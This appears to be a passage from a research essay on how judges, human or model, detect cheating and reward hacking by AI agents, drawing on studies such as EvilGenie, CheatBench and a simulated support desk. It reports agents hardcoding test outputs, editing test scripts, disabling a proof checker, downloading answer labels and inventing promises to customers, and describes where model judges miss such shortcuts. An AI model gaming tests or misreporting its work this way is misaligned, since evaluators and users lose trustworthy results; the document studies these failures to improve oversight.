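In one example, two systems each hold a secret bit, and the policy requires that the set of possible outputs not depend on the secret. The first system chooses freely between printing 0, printing 1 and printing the secret. It satisfies the policy because it can print either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. The second system always prints the secret, so it violates the policy. But every run of the second system is also a possible run of the first, so inspecting one run can't establish whether a system satisfies the policy.

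Clarkson and Schneider are concerned with keeping secrets from users, but their definitions transfer readily to solvers. The contents of the answer file take the place of the secret, and the submitted answer takes the place of the low user's observation. Let *A*(*x*, *f*, *r*) be the answer that a solver submits when *x* is the task material, *f* the content of the file and *r* the solver's random choices. The answer is independent of the file if

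*A*(*x*, *f*, *r*) = *A*(*x*, *f*′, *r*) for all *f* and *f*′.

Each side of the equation describes a different run, and an ordinary trajectory records only one of them.

### One multiplication, run twice

Suppose a solver must multiply 17 by 24 and can read a file that contains the answer, 408. An evaluator runs each of four solvers once with this file and once with a file that contains 999, keeping everything else the same. The last column is for a third run, without a file.

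| Solver | Opens the file? | File contains 408 | File contains 999 | No file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies without looking | No | 408 | 408 | 408 |
| Looks, but submits its own product | Yes | 408 | 408 | 408 |
| Copies, but could have multiplied | Yes | 408 | 999 | 408 |
| Copies, and cannot multiply | Yes | 408 | 999 | No answer |

With the original file, all four solvers give the right answer, so an outcome check passes them all. An access check flags the three that open the file. Changing the file's content to 999 exposes the two that copy from it.

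A solver that can multiply but copies its answer from the file is hard to classify. It would have found 408 anyway, so comparing a run with the original file to a run without it would not reveal the copying. Yet the number it submitted came from the file. Noninterference classes this solver as dependent on the file because the definition covers every possible content of the file, and a file containing 999 would lead to a different answer from no file. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, calls the proper treatment of causal factors in such models "very tricky".

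A judge with only a record of the original run may be unable to distinguish this copier from the solver that looks at the file and then submits its own product. Both open the file and submit 408. If neither writes out its working, their trajectories can be identical, and the argument about identical views applies.

One record can be enough if it contains the code that produced the answer. Anyone with the telecom agent's conversion code can work out what the agent would have written if the labels had been different, so there is no real doubt that the clusters depend on the labels. The method is harder to infer when the solver reads the file into its context, the text the language model works from, and then composes an answer. The trajectory then shows that 408 went in and 408 came out. It may also contain some arithmetic in between, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how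 it reached its answer.

Two runs can prove that a solver's answer depends on the file, but not that it is independent of the file. Clarkson and Schneider call a policy *k*-safety if at most *k* traces are always enough to expose a violation, so independence from the file is 2-safety. If a solver gives 408 both times, however, it may have ignored the file, or it may have rejected 999 as implausible and would have copied 418. Proving independence requires reasoning about all pairs of runs. Researchers do this for ordinary programs by self-composition. They join two copies of the program, rename the variables in the second copy, and prove that the outputs agree whenever the public inputs do. This turns a question about pairs of runs into a question about single runs of a larger program. Self-composition requires a program that people can analyze, which a large language model is not.

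Most solvers also make random choices that an evaluator can't hold fixed, so two answers may differ by chance. The evaluator therefore has to compare success rates over many runs. Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time without the file and always right with it. The file makes the difference in a tenth of the runs, but the evaluator can't tell from one correct answer whether it did so in that run. Clarkson and Schneider allow their observer to reset and restart the system, as an evaluator does when rerunning a task under changed conditions.

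### Which of the two to forbid

A solver can read the file without being influenced by it, like the one that looks but submits its own product. The answer can also influence a solver that never opens the file, for example through an error message or through the grader's responses to repeated guesses. Security researchers faced the same gap between access rules and the goal those rules serve. According to a Purdue University lecture on noninterference, the Bell–LaPadula model, a classic scheme for controlling access to classified data, describes mechanisms for preventing illegal information flow but doesn't define what it means for no such flow to occur.

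Zheng and colleagues use both notions. Their question about the telecom clusters concerns influence, while their rule that a mere attempt counts as a violation is closer to a rule about access. In the theorem-proving run where the agent switched off the proof checker, it had also tried to edit a stored build cache and then given up. That edit never entered the submitted patch and didn't cause the accepted result, so it would violate a rule about access but not one about influence. Zheng and colleagues found that benchmarks disagree about how to label failed exploits and honest solutions that follow an abandoned exploit.

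Cases like the copier that can multiply may well occur in practice. In the 314 reward-hacking runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the run, after the agent had done legitimate work. Some of those agents might have finished the task honestly, but we can't tell how many from the recorded runs alone.

If a rule forbids accessing the answer, a judge can check compliance from one complete record, but it will also flag solvers that looked at the answer and didn't use it. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends partly on what the verdict is for. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a solver can multiply has little reason to fail one that copied a product it could have computed. In training, however, rewarding that run makes the solver more likely to copy again, including on problems it can't yet do.

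## Where does a judge get its standard of what was intended?

Most task descriptions give a goal but little guidance on how to reach it. The telecom task is better than most because the Terminal-Bench team at least tells agents not to look for solutions online. A judge given no such rule will still return a verdict, so its standard must come from somewhere else.

### Seven sources of authority

Mughal and Bilal sort test oracles by their "source of authority", meaning what one would cite to defend a pass or a fail. Their running example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so the function should return "false" for 1900. An oracle could get that answer from any of seven sources, and the last column counts the studies in their review that rely mainly on each.

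| Source | What the oracle would use for the year 1900 | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written rule, such as the function's documentation | 35 |
| Implementation | The behavior of the current code, or its existing tests | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | Whatever the model learned about leap years in training | 17 |
| A person | Criteria that someone supplies for this judgment | 7 |
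| A reference program | A separately written leap-year function | 5 |
| An earlier version | The previous release's answer | 2 |
| General signs of failure | A crash or a malformed output | 0 |

The choice of source matters when the code is wrong. Suppose the programmer forgot the rule about centuries, so the leap-year function returns "true" for 1900. An oracle based on the documentation would catch the bug, but a crash detector or an oracle based on the current code would accept it. A language model has probably learned the rule, but someone who disputes its verdict has no document to check it against. In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle needs no external specification. Mughal and Bilal argue that an oracle's source limits how far anyone should trust its verdict, but this is a conceptual claim, and they don't compare error rates.

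Fewer of these sources are useful for checking the method. A reference program can supply the right answer, but it shows only one way to reach it, and a judge that treats that way as the only one will flag legitimate alternatives, as PyBryt would with quickselect. Existing tests usually check results. That mostly leaves written rules, a person's criteria and the model's own standard for cheating. Asking a model only whether the agent cheated doesn't give it a specification in Mughal and Bilal's sense, because the question doesn't describe the intended behavior.

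A model can also write its criteria down before it judges, which lets people inspect the standard, though it may still be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that operate websites, in which a model first turns the task into a scoring rubric. The rubrics often contained "phantom criteria", requirements that the user never stated. When one call to the model both wrote and applied the rubric, the criteria also tended to fit whatever the agent had done, so the researchers had the model write the rubric without seeing the run.

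Even an explicit instruction may leave the intended method open. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table through Resy, and the agent books it through OpenTable instead. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users mainly want the table and would be flexible about the platform. But a restaurant owner who is testing Resy would want the judge to fail the same run.

### More than one true oracle

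Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) raise this problem for ordinary software in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*. Much of the literature assumes that each system has a single true oracle, which they call "an unreasonable assumption". Software engineering is partly a social process, so one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. If engineers disagree about whether a test should pass, there may be no ground truth. They then set this difficulty aside by assuming agreement, and suggest that in practice whoever wrote a code change could decide.

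In the terms of the merge-sort exercise, two people may hold different specifications, so a judge can be sound for one and unsound for the other. Evaluators of AI agents do hold different specifications. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of hacking tasks, also counts failed attempts and probing of the infrastructure. It flags a web search if the query names the challenge or its event. The earlier study it builds on relied on confirmed downloads of published solutions. If an agent searches for a challenge by name, finds nothing and then solves it honestly, it has cheated by the standard of *Every Model Cheats* but not by that of the earlier study.

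The standard also depends on the task's setting. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that consulting an existing proof can be proper in an ordinary research request but cheating in a job interview. The solver may also read the situation differently from the evaluator. When AISI asked models about actions it had classed as cheating, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The models often called the actions allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

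### Gray areas in EvilGenie

Gabor and colleagues built EvilGenie from 154 hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent has ten minutes to work in a folder that holds the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, all of which it can read and edit. The researchers hold out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent, and run them after it has finished.

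Their main experiment covered three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three automatic methods screened submissions for reward hacking: the held-out tests, a check for edits to the test files, and model judges. A person made the final decision on every submission that any method flagged.

The measured rate of reward hacking can depend heavily on whether heuristic solutions, which pass many tests without solving the whole problem, count as hacking. With GPT-5 as the judge, Claude Sonnet 4's rate is 4.5% if they don't count and 25.3% if they do. Claude Code submitted a heuristic solution on 20.7% of the 145 problems with sound tests, compared with 0.7% for Codex and none for Gemini.

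The judge's instructions don't make this distinction clear either. They list returning fixed outputs for known test inputs as reward hacking, but they also list "detecting specific test patterns and returning pre-computed answers" as a heuristic that may be valid. A program that recognizes a test input and returns a stored answer fits both descriptions.

The other nine problems are ambiguous because their tests either accept only one of several valid answers or include cases that contradict the problem statement. In one, the program receives a number *N* and must find positive whole numbers *A* and *M* such that *N* is the smallest positive *n* for which *Aⁿ* − 1 is a multiple of *M*. For *N* = 1, every *A* works if *M* is 1, but the tests accept only *A* = 20250126, which an agent has almost no way of producing except by copying it from the test file.

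Codex hardcoded test cases on four of the nine ambiguous problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. On the other 145 problems, they did so on one, three and zero respectively. Gabor and colleagues label the hardcoding as reward hacking in both groups. But an agent that can find a valid pair for every *N*, and hardcodes only the pairs needed to pass the tests, has arguably done the task. The researchers concede that "fixing" the test file of an ambiguous problem to accept every correct output could reasonably count as benign or even desirable.

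Edits to the test files raise similar doubts. Gemini deleted the test files on five problems after its program had passed, apparently to clean up, and Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned but not reward hacking. On another problem, it edited the test script to fix a supposed error in how the script handled input and output, and the edit also removed the time limit. Its submitted program was correct and also passed the original script. The researchers counted this as reward hacking, but another reviewer could reasonably have disagreed.

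The held-out tests flagged some legitimate attempts and missed some heuristics. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, visible and held-out, because the problem's test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. No hardcoded solution to an unambiguous problem passed the held-out tests, so these tests work better against hardcoded solutions than against heuristic ones.

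### The judges' errors

Gabor and colleagues compared several model judges' decisions with the human decisions on the 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, of which 290 were for unambiguous problems and 18 for ambiguous ones. The table shows how many errors five of the judges made.

| Judge | Unambiguous: wrong flags | Unambiguous: misses | Ambiguous: wrong flags | Ambiguous: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
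| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5 made one known error on 290 unambiguous submissions and four on 18 ambiguous ones. In the first group, it wrongly flagged a legitimate program that contained an adjustable parameter, which it mistook for a heuristic.

The stronger judges do better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the unambiguous problems, but every judge makes three or four errors on the ambiguous ones. We would expect this if many of those errors are disputes about the label, which a more capable judge can't settle. The individual cases support this reading. Two of GPT-5's wrong flags concern programs that compute the right number and then special-case how many decimal places to print, because the tests demand a different precision for each answer. Both of its misses involve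 a problem that allows only positive integers but has a faulty test that expects an answer containing 0. The solver had added code to pass that test. The judge never sees the tests, so the extra code may have looked like an honest mistake. Gabor and colleagues call this case debatable and say they had not anticipated it when they wrote the judge's instructions.

The good result on unambiguous problems rests on very few cases. The researchers count 12 true cases of reward hacking in the comparison, only four of them on unambiguous problems. A judge that misses half of such cases would still catch all four about one time in sixteen.

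They also reviewed only 27 problems by hand, nearly all because a detector had flagged something, and spot-checked some of the rest. A shortcut that every detector missed would therefore probably count as a legitimate solution, so the judges' miss rates may be higher than the table shows. Gabor and colleagues add that contest problems are probably easier to judge than work on large codebases.

### How often people agree

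Several studies from 2026 measured agreement on labels of this kind, and it depended heavily on the question asked. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of reward hacking in code generation, an outside annotator labeled 305 runs without seeing the model judge's labels. The annotator agreed with the study's final labels in 97.0% of cases on whether a run contained a shortcut, but in only 78.5% on the exact kind. Most of the disagreements were between neighboring categories, such as hardcoding and special-casing. The human reviewers in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) agreed well overall but rejected more of the examples in subjective categories.

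Agreement looks weaker when two people label ordinary benchmark runs. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had two of the authors independently label 39 runs that had passed their tests. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases, or 87.2%. A common measure that corrects for chance is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

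where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Here κ was only 0.25, which implies a *p*ₑ of about 83%. When two people give most runs the same label, they will agree most of the time even if they never agree about the rare cases. One of the two authors was also consistently harsher than the other, which suggests different standards more than careless reading.

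Rosset and colleagues found less agreement about how well an agent had carried out a web task (κ of 0.36 to 0.45) than about whether it had succeeded (0.53 to 0.57). Their process score measures the quality of the work and was not designed to detect shortcuts, so agreement on it is only a rough guide to agreement about methods.

Disagreement of this sort sets a limit on measured accuracy. Suppose reviewers A and B give different labels to a share *d* of the runs. On each of those runs, the judge's verdict must differ from at least one of theirs, so its error rates measured against A and against B satisfy

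*e*(A) + *e*(B) ≥ *d*.

Luo and colleagues had two authors assign one of three labels to each of 39 runs, and the two disagreed on 8. However a judge labels those eight, it will disagree with at least one of the two authors on four or more, which is an error rate of at least 10% across all 39 runs by that author's labels. They report that their judges matched the human label on all 31 runs where the two authors agreed. This is good evidence that the judges handle clear cases, but it excludes the runs on which a judge could most easily go wrong.

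### Rules, third verdicts and human review

An evaluator can reduce the disagreement by telling judges in advance which methods are forbidden, as Phan and colleagues do. In a task about finding where a photograph was taken, for example, reading a planted file of coordinates is cheating, but noticing that the photograph's metadata points to the file is not. They usually don't state the rule to the solver, arguing that an explicit ban turns the task into a test of instruction following and suggests to the solver that someone is checking.

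This objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure how readily a model cheats, but an evaluator who wants a valid score has less reason to hide the rule from the solver. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompts lowered GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score from 47.4% to 2.8%, although Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%.

Clearer wording can reduce the use of an unintended method even when the prompt doesn't forbid that method. In a chess task where the agent could reach a chess engine, the original prompt described the task as a test of the ability "to beat current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no agent can do by its own play. After Phan and colleagues changed this to a test of chess ability "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's use of the engine fell from 90% to 15% of 20 games. Some agents given the original prompt may have thought the engine was allowed.

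Written rules still require judgment about what counts as cheating. CheatBench counts a failed attempt to read a planted proof as cheating in one of its two mathematics settings, but counts only a successful attempt in the other. Rules also can't settle cases their writers never imagined, such as EvilGenie's faulty test.

Luo and colleagues handle such cases with a third verdict, dividing passing runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations. A violation requires evidence of a concrete mechanism, of intent, and of relevance to the grade. One agent wrote all seven tests that a task requested but put them in a new file instead of the existing one that the rubric required. The grader passed it anyway. Luo and colleagues call this pass unearned but don't accuse the agent of reward hacking, since the fault lay with the task or its grader. The distinction is useful for repairs, but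 it adds another boundary to disagree about. The two authors agreed on 34 runs with two labels and on only 31 with three. Requiring intent also brings back the question of motive, which is irrelevant to a benchmark score.

The remaining option is to send doubtful cases to people. This is expensive, and reviewers never see a shortcut that the judge confidently passes. Reviewers are also not independent if they see the judge's reasoning first. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators their judge's verdict and scores, the annotators changed 16.6% of their own verdicts on success, nearly all from success to failure. The researchers attribute this to failures that the annotators had missed. The revised labels may well be better, but agreement with them is weaker evidence that the judge is right.

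Human review also works best with a written rule already in place, because reviewers without one have to use their own standard, as the harsher of the two authors in Luo and colleagues' study may have done. Harman and colleagues' suggestion for code changes would also apply to AI tasks, with the task's author deciding the doubtful cases. The author can then add each decision to the judge's instructions as a rule for later runs of the same kind.

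## How can a judge be tested with planted faults?

When people disagree about which runs are faulty, they can't measure a judge's errors precisely. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by making the faulty runs themselves. If they copy a correct run and spoil one step, they know which version is faulty, and where, without asking a reviewer.

Software testers have long planted faults in programs to find out whether their tests would catch them, a technique called *mutation testing*. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace it to a student paper Richard Lipton wrote in 1971.

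### Killing mutants

A *mutant* is a copy of a correct program with one deliberate fault. The traditional procedure has four steps:

1. Run the tests on the original program. If it fails any of them, fix it before going on.
2. Make mutants by applying simple rules to the code. One such rule replaces an "and" with an "or".
3. Run the tests on each mutant. If any test gives a different result than it gave for the original, the tests have *killed* the mutant. Otherwise the mutant has *survived*.
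4. Compute the *mutation score*, which is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that some test could kill.

*Lecture 2*, a set of university lecture notes, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. It returns *a* if *a* < *b*, and otherwise returns *b*. For both inputs in the table, the right answer is 1.

| Mutant | Input *a* = 2, *b* = 1 | Input *a* = 1, *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
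| Tests *a* > *b* instead of *a* < *b* | Returns 2, killed | Returns 2, killed |
| Always returns *b* | Returns 1, survives | Returns 2, killed |
| Tests *a* ≤ *b* instead of *a* < *b* | Returns 1, survives | Returns 1, survives |

A tester who uses only the input (2, 1) scores 1/2. The mutant that always returns *b* survives because no test puts the smaller number first. Adding the input (1, 2) kills it and raises the score to 2/2.

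The last mutant in the table is an *equivalent mutant*. It runs differently from the original only when *a* equals *b*, and even then both return the same number, so no test can kill it and the score excludes it. Someone must first recognize that it is equivalent, and no algorithm can do this for every program. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent.

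Many other mutants are so crude that almost any test kills them, so they raise the score without revealing much about the tests. To get subtler ones, Kiele and colleagues showed language models the existing tests for short Python problems and asked for a bug that would pass them. On one benchmark, 87.7% of the attempts produced a mutant that passed those tests but failed a larger hidden set, compared with 12.2% when the prompt didn't include the tests.

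Testers can't plant every possible fault, so they rely on two assumptions that DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward introduced in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that when programmers get a program wrong, it is usually close to a correct one. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, add that the programmer must have understood the task well. The *coupling effect* is that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. The coupling effect has some experimental support. According to Jia and Harman, Jeff Offutt found that tests written to kill mutants with one change also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three.

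The competent programmer hypothesis fits a solver that makes a mistake while trying to do the task much better than it fits one that cheats. The agent that downloaded the telecom labels had built nothing close to an entity-resolution pipeline, and no small edit would have turned its run into an honest one. Catching small planted mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a judge would notice this kind of shortcut.

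### Weak and strong mutation

Whether a test kills a mutant can depend on what the tester observes. For example, after one round of the looping program that doubles its input, the stored value is usually wrong but the output is still right. In *strong mutation*, a test kills a mutant only if the output differs, so one round isn't enough. In *weak mutation*, which William Howden proposed in 1982, a difference in the program's internal state is enough, so one round usually kills the mutant.

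Staats and colleagues argue that these are one technique with different oracles. They treat whatever distinguishes the mutant from the original as the oracle, and ask whether the tests and the oracle together catch every mutant. For a set *M* of mutants, a set *TS* of tests and an oracle *o*, the requirement is that

for every *m* in *M*, there is a *t* in *TS* such that *o*(*t*, *m*) does not hold.

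A tester can meet this requirement with a few simple tests if the oracle observes a lot. If the oracle observes only the output, the tests must make every fault affect the output. The mutation score therefore measures the tests and the oracle together.

With this formulation, an evaluator can easily test judges by keeping the faulty runs fixed and varying the judge. But the requirement covers only mutants, so an oracle that rejects everything meets it. Staats and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the oracle makes no false rejections, and the traditional procedure avoids it in step 1 by requiring the original program to pass. A model judge may make false rejections, so the evaluator also has to test it on the original runs.

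### A simulated support desk

Mohammadi tested judges in this way on a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A fixed script acts as the agent. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds the authorized amount or escalates the case, and replies to the customer. Like a real payment system, the desk will refund an order even if nobody has checked its eligibility.

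To plant a fault, a program edits the script at one point and replays it in a fresh copy of the desk. The tool responses in the faulty run therefore result from the edit and don't have to be written by hand. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types, and added 100 clean runs. In 175 of the 300 faulty runs, the customer still gets the correct refund or escalation. These runs are the most similar to shortcuts, because a check of that outcome would pass them.

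Two of the judges used the same open model, which has 14 billion parameters. One received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, while the other received every step and was instructed to check each one. Both had the desk's written procedure and a list of the six fault types. Mohammadi also told the reply-only judge that being unable to see the steps was not evidence of a fault.

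| Planted fault | Reply to customer | Flagged by reply-only judge | Flagged by step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Unchanged | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | Unchanged | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Unchanged | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | Unchanged | 76% | 100% |
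| Stops before acting on the request | Changed | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Changed | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean runs) | – | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge can't detect unauthorized refunds, because the reply in the faulty runs has exactly the same text as the reply in the clean run. Its results on the faulty runs alone could still make it seem fairly good at catching them.

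### Paired discrimination

The program makes each faulty run from a correct run, called its *clean parent*. *Paired discrimination*, written Δ, is the judge's flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on their clean parents. It ranges from −1 to +1, and a judge whose flags don't depend on the fault scores 0 on average, however many runs it flags.

For example, the reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 runs with invented promises and 17 of their parents. The 50 pairs divide as follows.

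| | Parent flagged | Parent passed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty run flagged | 15 | 10 |
| Faulty run passed | 2 | 23 |

So Δ = (25 − 17)/50 = +0.16. The 15 pairs in which the judge flagged both runs raise its flag rate but add nothing to Δ, because the judge flagged those replies even without the promise. Counting only the pairs on which the two verdicts differ gives the same result, (10 − 2)/50.

On the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge's paired discrimination was exactly zero, in line with the argument about identical views. Mohammadi included these faults partly as a control with a known answer. The experiment also shows how misleading the plain flag rate can be. The judge flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs whose replies granted a refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in three of the four scenarios that call for escalation. The two fault types with flag rates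 of 74% and 76% can occur only where a refund is due.

The flag rate was also unstable. Two months later, Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software. The rates on these four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ was still zero. Someone comparing only flag rates would have thought the judge had become much worse.

The step-checking judge had a Δ of +1.00 on all four types. It flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones, although with so few clean runs its actual false rejection rate could be as high as 3.6%.

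Another judge used the same step-checking prompt with a smaller model of 8 billion parameters. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, and its Δ was zero or slightly negative on every fault type. This failure doesn't show in the F1 score, a popular summary statistic that combines the share of faults a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right. The small judge's F1 was 0.852, compared with 0.712 for the larger model when it saw only the reply. Because three quarters of the runs were faulty, a judge could get a high F1 by flagging everything.

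The small judge did, however, name the faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. It apparently detected something about the faults that its verdicts didn't reflect. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with this model, so the prompt may partly explain the poor verdicts.

### Faults in plain view

The step-checking judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, even though it had the replies that contained them. The procedure in its prompt also required the agent to assert only what its observations supported. In one run, the agent ends its reply by telling the customer that it has canceled a linked subscription, which appears nowhere else in the trajectory. The judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure.

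Keyword searches of the judge's 41 explanations suggest that it hadn't skipped the reply, since 39 mention the reply and 11 mention the invented content and accept it. Detection depended heavily on the wording of the promise. Of the four invented sentences, the judge flagged an apology with a voucher all 8 times, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs combined. Its Δ of +0.18 on this type therefore depends mostly on how often the voucher came up.

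A majority vote over three samples didn't help. In 32 of the 42 cases it missed, none of the three samples had flagged the promise, so the errors were mostly consistent ones, which repeated sampling can't remove.

### Separating the view from the instruction

Mohammadi gave the two larger judges different material and different instructions, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the improvement. Mohammadi therefore published predictions and then tested all four combinations of material and instructions. This test also included the 41 clean parents missing from the original set, so every fault was paired with its clean parent.

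| Judge sees | Judge's task | Clean runs flagged (of 141) | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

As expected, neither instruction helped the judge catch faults that left the reply unchanged when it couldn't see the steps. (The −0.01 comes from one pair in which the model gave different verdicts on identical input.) The instruction did matter when the judge saw every step. When told to report only problems with the reply, it still flagged all 100 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount, but it caught only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups, which do less obvious harm.

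The invented promises remained difficult under both instructions. When the evaluator could see every step, Δ on those promises was +0.26 if it was told to judge the reply and +0.18 if it was told to check each step, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the trajectory might help, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

### Mutated class diagrams

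Mohammadi could label every run exactly because the support desk has a written procedure and a scripted agent. Many tasks don't have a single correct solution to start from. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) applied mutation testing to one such task, drawing class diagrams. These diagrams show the main concepts in a software system's domain, their attributes and the relationships between them. Experts can draw different but equally good diagrams from the same written description. It is easier to make a given diagram worse, for example by deleting a class that the description requires.

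The researchers wrote 11 mutation rules and applied them to 50 diagrams with descriptions, producing 547 mutants. Five rules delete, add or reverse something automatically, and a language model writes a plausible but unwanted addition for the other six. The researchers tested six judges, pairing each of three language models with each of two prompts. Each judge listed the problems it found in a diagram, and a mutant counted as killed if any listed problem was similar enough in meaning to the planted one.

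The judges caught 82.4% of the planted faults overall. They caught 97.8% of attributes borrowed from an unrelated domain but only 62.3% of missing attributes, which suggests that they notice irrelevant additions more readily than omissions. Because of this gap, an evaluator can raise the overall figure by planting more of the easy faults.

Delcourt and colleagues also asked people to check the problems the judges reported on ten unmutated diagrams. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5 mini had almost the same kill rate, 87.1% and 86.6%, but the reviewers upheld 63.7% of the problems Codex reported and only 35.5% of those GPT-5 mini reported. A judge that lists many problems has more chances to match the planted one. Running the same matching procedure on each mutant's original diagram would reveal matches that occur by chance.

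Across the six judges, the kill rate and the share of valid complaints had a correlation of 0.62, and the two measures ranked 11 of the 15 pairs of judges in the same order. Delcourt and colleagues take this as support for using mutants in preliminary comparisons. That seems reasonable, but with only six judges a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. The human judgments of validity were also not very reliable, since pairs of reviewers gave the same label to only 65% of the complaints before an additional reviewer settled the disagreements.

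A planted fault may do little or no harm, much like an equivalent mutant in mutation testing. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult mutants by hand and found 10 in which the change did little harm to the diagram. A judge that passes one of these may be right, but the test counts it as an error. The same could happen with planted shortcuts if the edit produces a method that a reasonable task author would accept.

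### Broken mutants

A technical error can also spoil a test that uses planted faults. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had language models write correct and incorrect answers about Turkish texts, then asked other models to pick the correct one. One judge chose correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. The gap persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 to 500 items, and it looked as if the judge was weak in Turkish.

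The cause was a setting that limited the length of the judges' one-letter verdicts. The setting also applied to one of the models writing the answers, and cut that model's incorrect answers to a few words. The gap disappeared after Ballı corrected the setting. No statistical check had revealed the mistake, and Ballı found it only by reading the answers.

Mistakes like this are easier to catch when a fixed edit creates the fault. In a second experiment, Ballı changed a number in 30 of 50 sentences and deliberately left the other 20 unaltered. A simple comparison with the original sentences identified all 20. Mistakes are also easier to catch in Mohammadi's planted faults and in those produced by Delcourt and colleagues' five automatic rules. For faults that a language model writes freely, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 from each source before computing any statistics.

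### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Even well-made mutants may differ from the faults that occur in practice. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied this using 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they compared the same test suite with and without the test that exposes the bug. If adding this test killed more mutants, they counted the bug as coupled to the mutants.

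They found this for 73% of the bugs. Of the other 95, 25 would have required stronger versions of existing mutation rules and 7 would have required new rules. In one of the 25, a program looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last. For the remaining 63 bugs, about 17% of the total, the researchers found no suitable rule.

Just and colleagues also found that test suites which kill more mutants tend to detect more real bugs, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests run. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger suites kill more mutants and detect more real bugs simply because they contain more tests. The correlation was weak when they controlled for size, and fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. Still, the suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly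 more real faults than random suites of the same size. Mutants are therefore useful for improving a test suite, but they poorly predict how many real bugs it will find. The same is probably true of judges, so planted faults are better for finding a judge's blind spots than for estimating how many shortcuts it will miss.

Mohammadi's support desk allows a small direct comparison between planted faults and faults a model makes on its own. The 14-billion-parameter model replaced the script as the agent in 60 runs. A program with eight rules about the procedure, together with a check of the outcome, found faults in 13 runs, and in all 13 the model had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, although it flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of testing.

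The planted version is easier to recognize. In the planted runs, the agent stopped and told the customer, "I am looking into this and will get back to you." In the seven real cases that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that implied it had resolved the matter.

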